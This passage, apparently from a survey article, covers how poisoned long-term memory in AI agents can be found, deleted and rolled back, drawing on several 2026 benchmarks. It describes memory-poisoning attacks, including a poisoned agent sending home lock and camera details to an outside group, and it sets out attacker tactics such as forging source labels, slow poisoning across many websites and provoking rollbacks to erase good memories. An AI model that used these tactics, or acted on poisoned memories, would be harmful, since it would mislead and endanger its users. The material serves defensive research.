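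Agents also create copies when they write about what they have done. Suppose the agent in the example pays an invoice on day 40 and notes that it used the supplier's "usual account". The note looks like a new record of the agent's own action, so the software may not link it to the guide. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studied this problem with a filter that hides revoked facts. The filter prevented every unsafe action when the agent saved nothing, but some got through once the agent stored its own decisions, because those new records had not been revoked. Derivation records therefore must include what the agent read before it acted.

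A copy can survive outside the memory store. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes rejected content that remained in the model's cache, which stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work. The content was no longer in the agent's input, but it could still influence the agent's actions after a rollback.

Recording every possible source of a memory makes deletion more thorough but also more destructive. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, which counts everything the model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory. When the software summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it summarized four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%.

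A simple formula explains the second figure. If an operator deletes a random share f of the turns, a memory with n sources loses at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of sources are poisoned at random, a summary of four sources has a 3.9% chance of including at least one poisoned source, and a summary of about 130 sources has a 73% chance. After deletion but before any rebuilding, the agent's F1 score on later questions (a measure of how well its answers match the correct ones) fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. The short summaries also scored higher before the deletion, so in this test they made repair easier without reducing the agent's recall.

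### What agents delete by mistake

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can repair their own memories without losing anything useful. Its 310 cases come from office work, daily life, and code and science. Each case specifies a malicious memory and the harmless memories that must survive. The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models.

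The agent first encountered the malicious content during an ordinary task, and the content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases on average. The researchers then made two copies of each poisoned memory and used one to give the agent a normal task that might trigger the harm. In one case, the agent sent details of a home's devices, locks, cameras and network to an outside after-sales group. The whole attack, from planting to harm, succeeded in 50.3% of cases.

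With the other copy, the agent received a neutral repair prompt that was the same in every case and did not identify the bad memory. Among the poisoned cases, agents removed or neutralized the poison in 86.3% and kept all the required harmless memories in 62.5%, but did both in only 56.1%. About 35% of the successful removals therefore also destroyed at least one required harmless memory, which a test that checked only for the poison would have missed.

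The table averages the share of fully successful repairs over the three language models.

| Memory system | With the agent OpenClaw | With the agent Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own memory files | 68% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 62% | 51% |
| Mem0-Graph | 60% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 90% | 31% |

A-MEM had the best result with one agent and the worst with the other, so an operator should test the exact combination of agent and memory system they plan to use. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, and a language model judged most of the results. It agreed with two human reviewers about 91% of the time.

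A real repair could be easier than the benchmark's because an owner who has found a false bank account can tell the agent exactly what to remove. It could also be harder, because the benchmark's repairs started from the memory as it stood right after the poison entered. In the example, the software had 60 days to spread the false account into other entries.

### Blocking a write instead of reversing it

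Some systems avoid part of this cleanup by checking an entry before they store it. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* describes a design called the Mediated Write-Path, in which the software that runs the agent has no permission to write to memory. Every proposed entry goes to a single gate, and only the gate can store it. In all 150 attack trials, a rejected entry left no stored record, no search entry and no new version number.

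The comparison system applied the same rules but wrote each entry to memory before checking it, then rolled it back if the check failed. The rollback removed the stored objects, but the memory's version number had already advanced, and tests showed that the rejected entry was visible until the rollback. The extra version number may be harmless, but making an entry visible before it is checked is a weakness because another session could read it and save a conclusion from it.

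The blocking gate worked this well only against entries its rules could detect. It stored every test entry that had an acceptable source and no suspicious keywords. When 20% of the source labels were wrong at random, it still kept out at least 86.7% of the attacks that depended on labels, but it failed when attackers forged the labels. The false bank account in the example would probably have passed the gate, so the operator would still need a way to remove it on day 60.

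*MemTX* (2026) combines the two approaches. It stores new memories in stages and allows irreversible actions only on those that are mature enough. If a memory later turns out to be bad, the repair also covers the entries that depend on it.

### What existing systems can undo

Few memory systems support rollback. Ding and colleagues found some form of it in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and none of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required.

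Commercial tools mostly offer narrower versions. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI can return a single memory to an earlier revision. In the example, this could restore the payment guide from day 19, but it would leave the false account in the original note and the summary. Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind one session, and OpenAI's Agents SDK can remove recent items from a session's history, but neither restores an agent's long-term memory.

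Records of origin are more common, appearing in 153 of the works. Ding and colleagues found that most of these records are logs for accountability and don't support deletion. They describe one exception, a repair method that withdraws everything derived from a deleted source and then restores only the entries that pass validation.

An operator can check a deletion by searching for the deleted fact, but finding nothing doesn't prove the fact is gone. Lin and colleagues describe two stricter tests. MemCut also gives the model the surviving records directly, in case ordinary search fails to find them. After-DeleteBench compares agents that saw the deleted information with agents that never did, and checks whether the information returns in a later session. For snapshots, *MemTxn* (2026) counts a rollback as successful only if it restores every active memory, and only after confirming that the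 fault persisted after the store was closed and reopened.

The documentation for version 0.2.2 of OWASP's Agent Memory Guard shows an operator saving a memory snapshot with the label "known-good" and restoring it later by its identifier. The label reflects only what the operator believed at the time, so the snapshot may contain poison that nobody had found yet. The tool also logs each decision about an entry, which could help an investigator work out when a problem began.

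The documentation doesn't mention deleting everything derived from a bad entry. The tool labels entries by type of source, according to Help Net Security, but an operator can't tell from a label such as "web" which summaries used a particular page.

### How attackers can abuse a rollback

Ding and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit rollback. After a restoration, an agent may repeat a request in slightly different words, and an outside service may treat it as new. The agent could then make the same payment twice or reuse a permission that it had already used up. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that attackers can also exploit a partial rollback that restores an agent's files but not the matching security records.

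Lin and colleagues add that an old snapshot can restore information the user has since deleted or access the user has withdrawn. They recommend applying current deletions and access rules to every snapshot before the agent uses it.

An attacker could also provoke a rollback to erase good memories. Suppose someone plants a false note, waits two months and then reports it. An operator who restores a snapshot from before the note was planted loses 600 genuine notes, which might include a warning about the attacker. Derivation-based deletion could also erase good memories if many summaries drew on the planted note, as the 73.0% loss in the LinEra test suggests. The surveys don't report such an attack, but it would rely only on the ordinary side effects of repair.

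An operator can limit the damage by quarantining suspect entries while investigating and by making every rollback reversible. ChronoMem's design should allow reversible rollbacks, because it restores a version by moving a pointer and keeps an append-only log of all writes. If the report of poisoning turns out to be a trick, the operator can move the pointer forward again.

### Twelve entries from twelve websites

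Slow poisoning makes both methods harder to use. Suppose an attacker places one false statement about a supplier on a different website each month, and the agent saves all twelve. After a year, the owner discovers one of them. Every snapshot from the last 30 days contains poison. Restoring a snapshot from before the first statement would remove the poison but also delete about 3,650 genuine notes. Similarly, returning a model to a year-old checkpoint would erase everything it had learned since.

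Derivation-based deletion removes the entry that the owner found and anything derived from it, but leaves the other eleven poisoned entries. The records show twelve unrelated websites, so nothing in them connects the entries. If all twelve contain the same bank account number, the owner can find them by searching for that number. If they only praise the supplier in different words, the owner has to search for the supplier's name, which will also return genuine opinions.

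Spreading planted notes out over time can also increase the damage from the cleanup. If the software writes one summary a month, twelve notes planted in the same month affect one summary, but one note a month for a year affects twelve. Removing all the poison then means deleting and rebuilding all twelve.

Even without restoring an old snapshot, the owner could compare it with the current memory to list everything the agent has learned about the supplier since it was taken. They could then quarantine all the claims that came from the web and rebuild the supplier's record from invoices and the owner's own statements. This would remove some claims from legitimate pages, but the owner wouldn't have to work out which pages the attacker had written.
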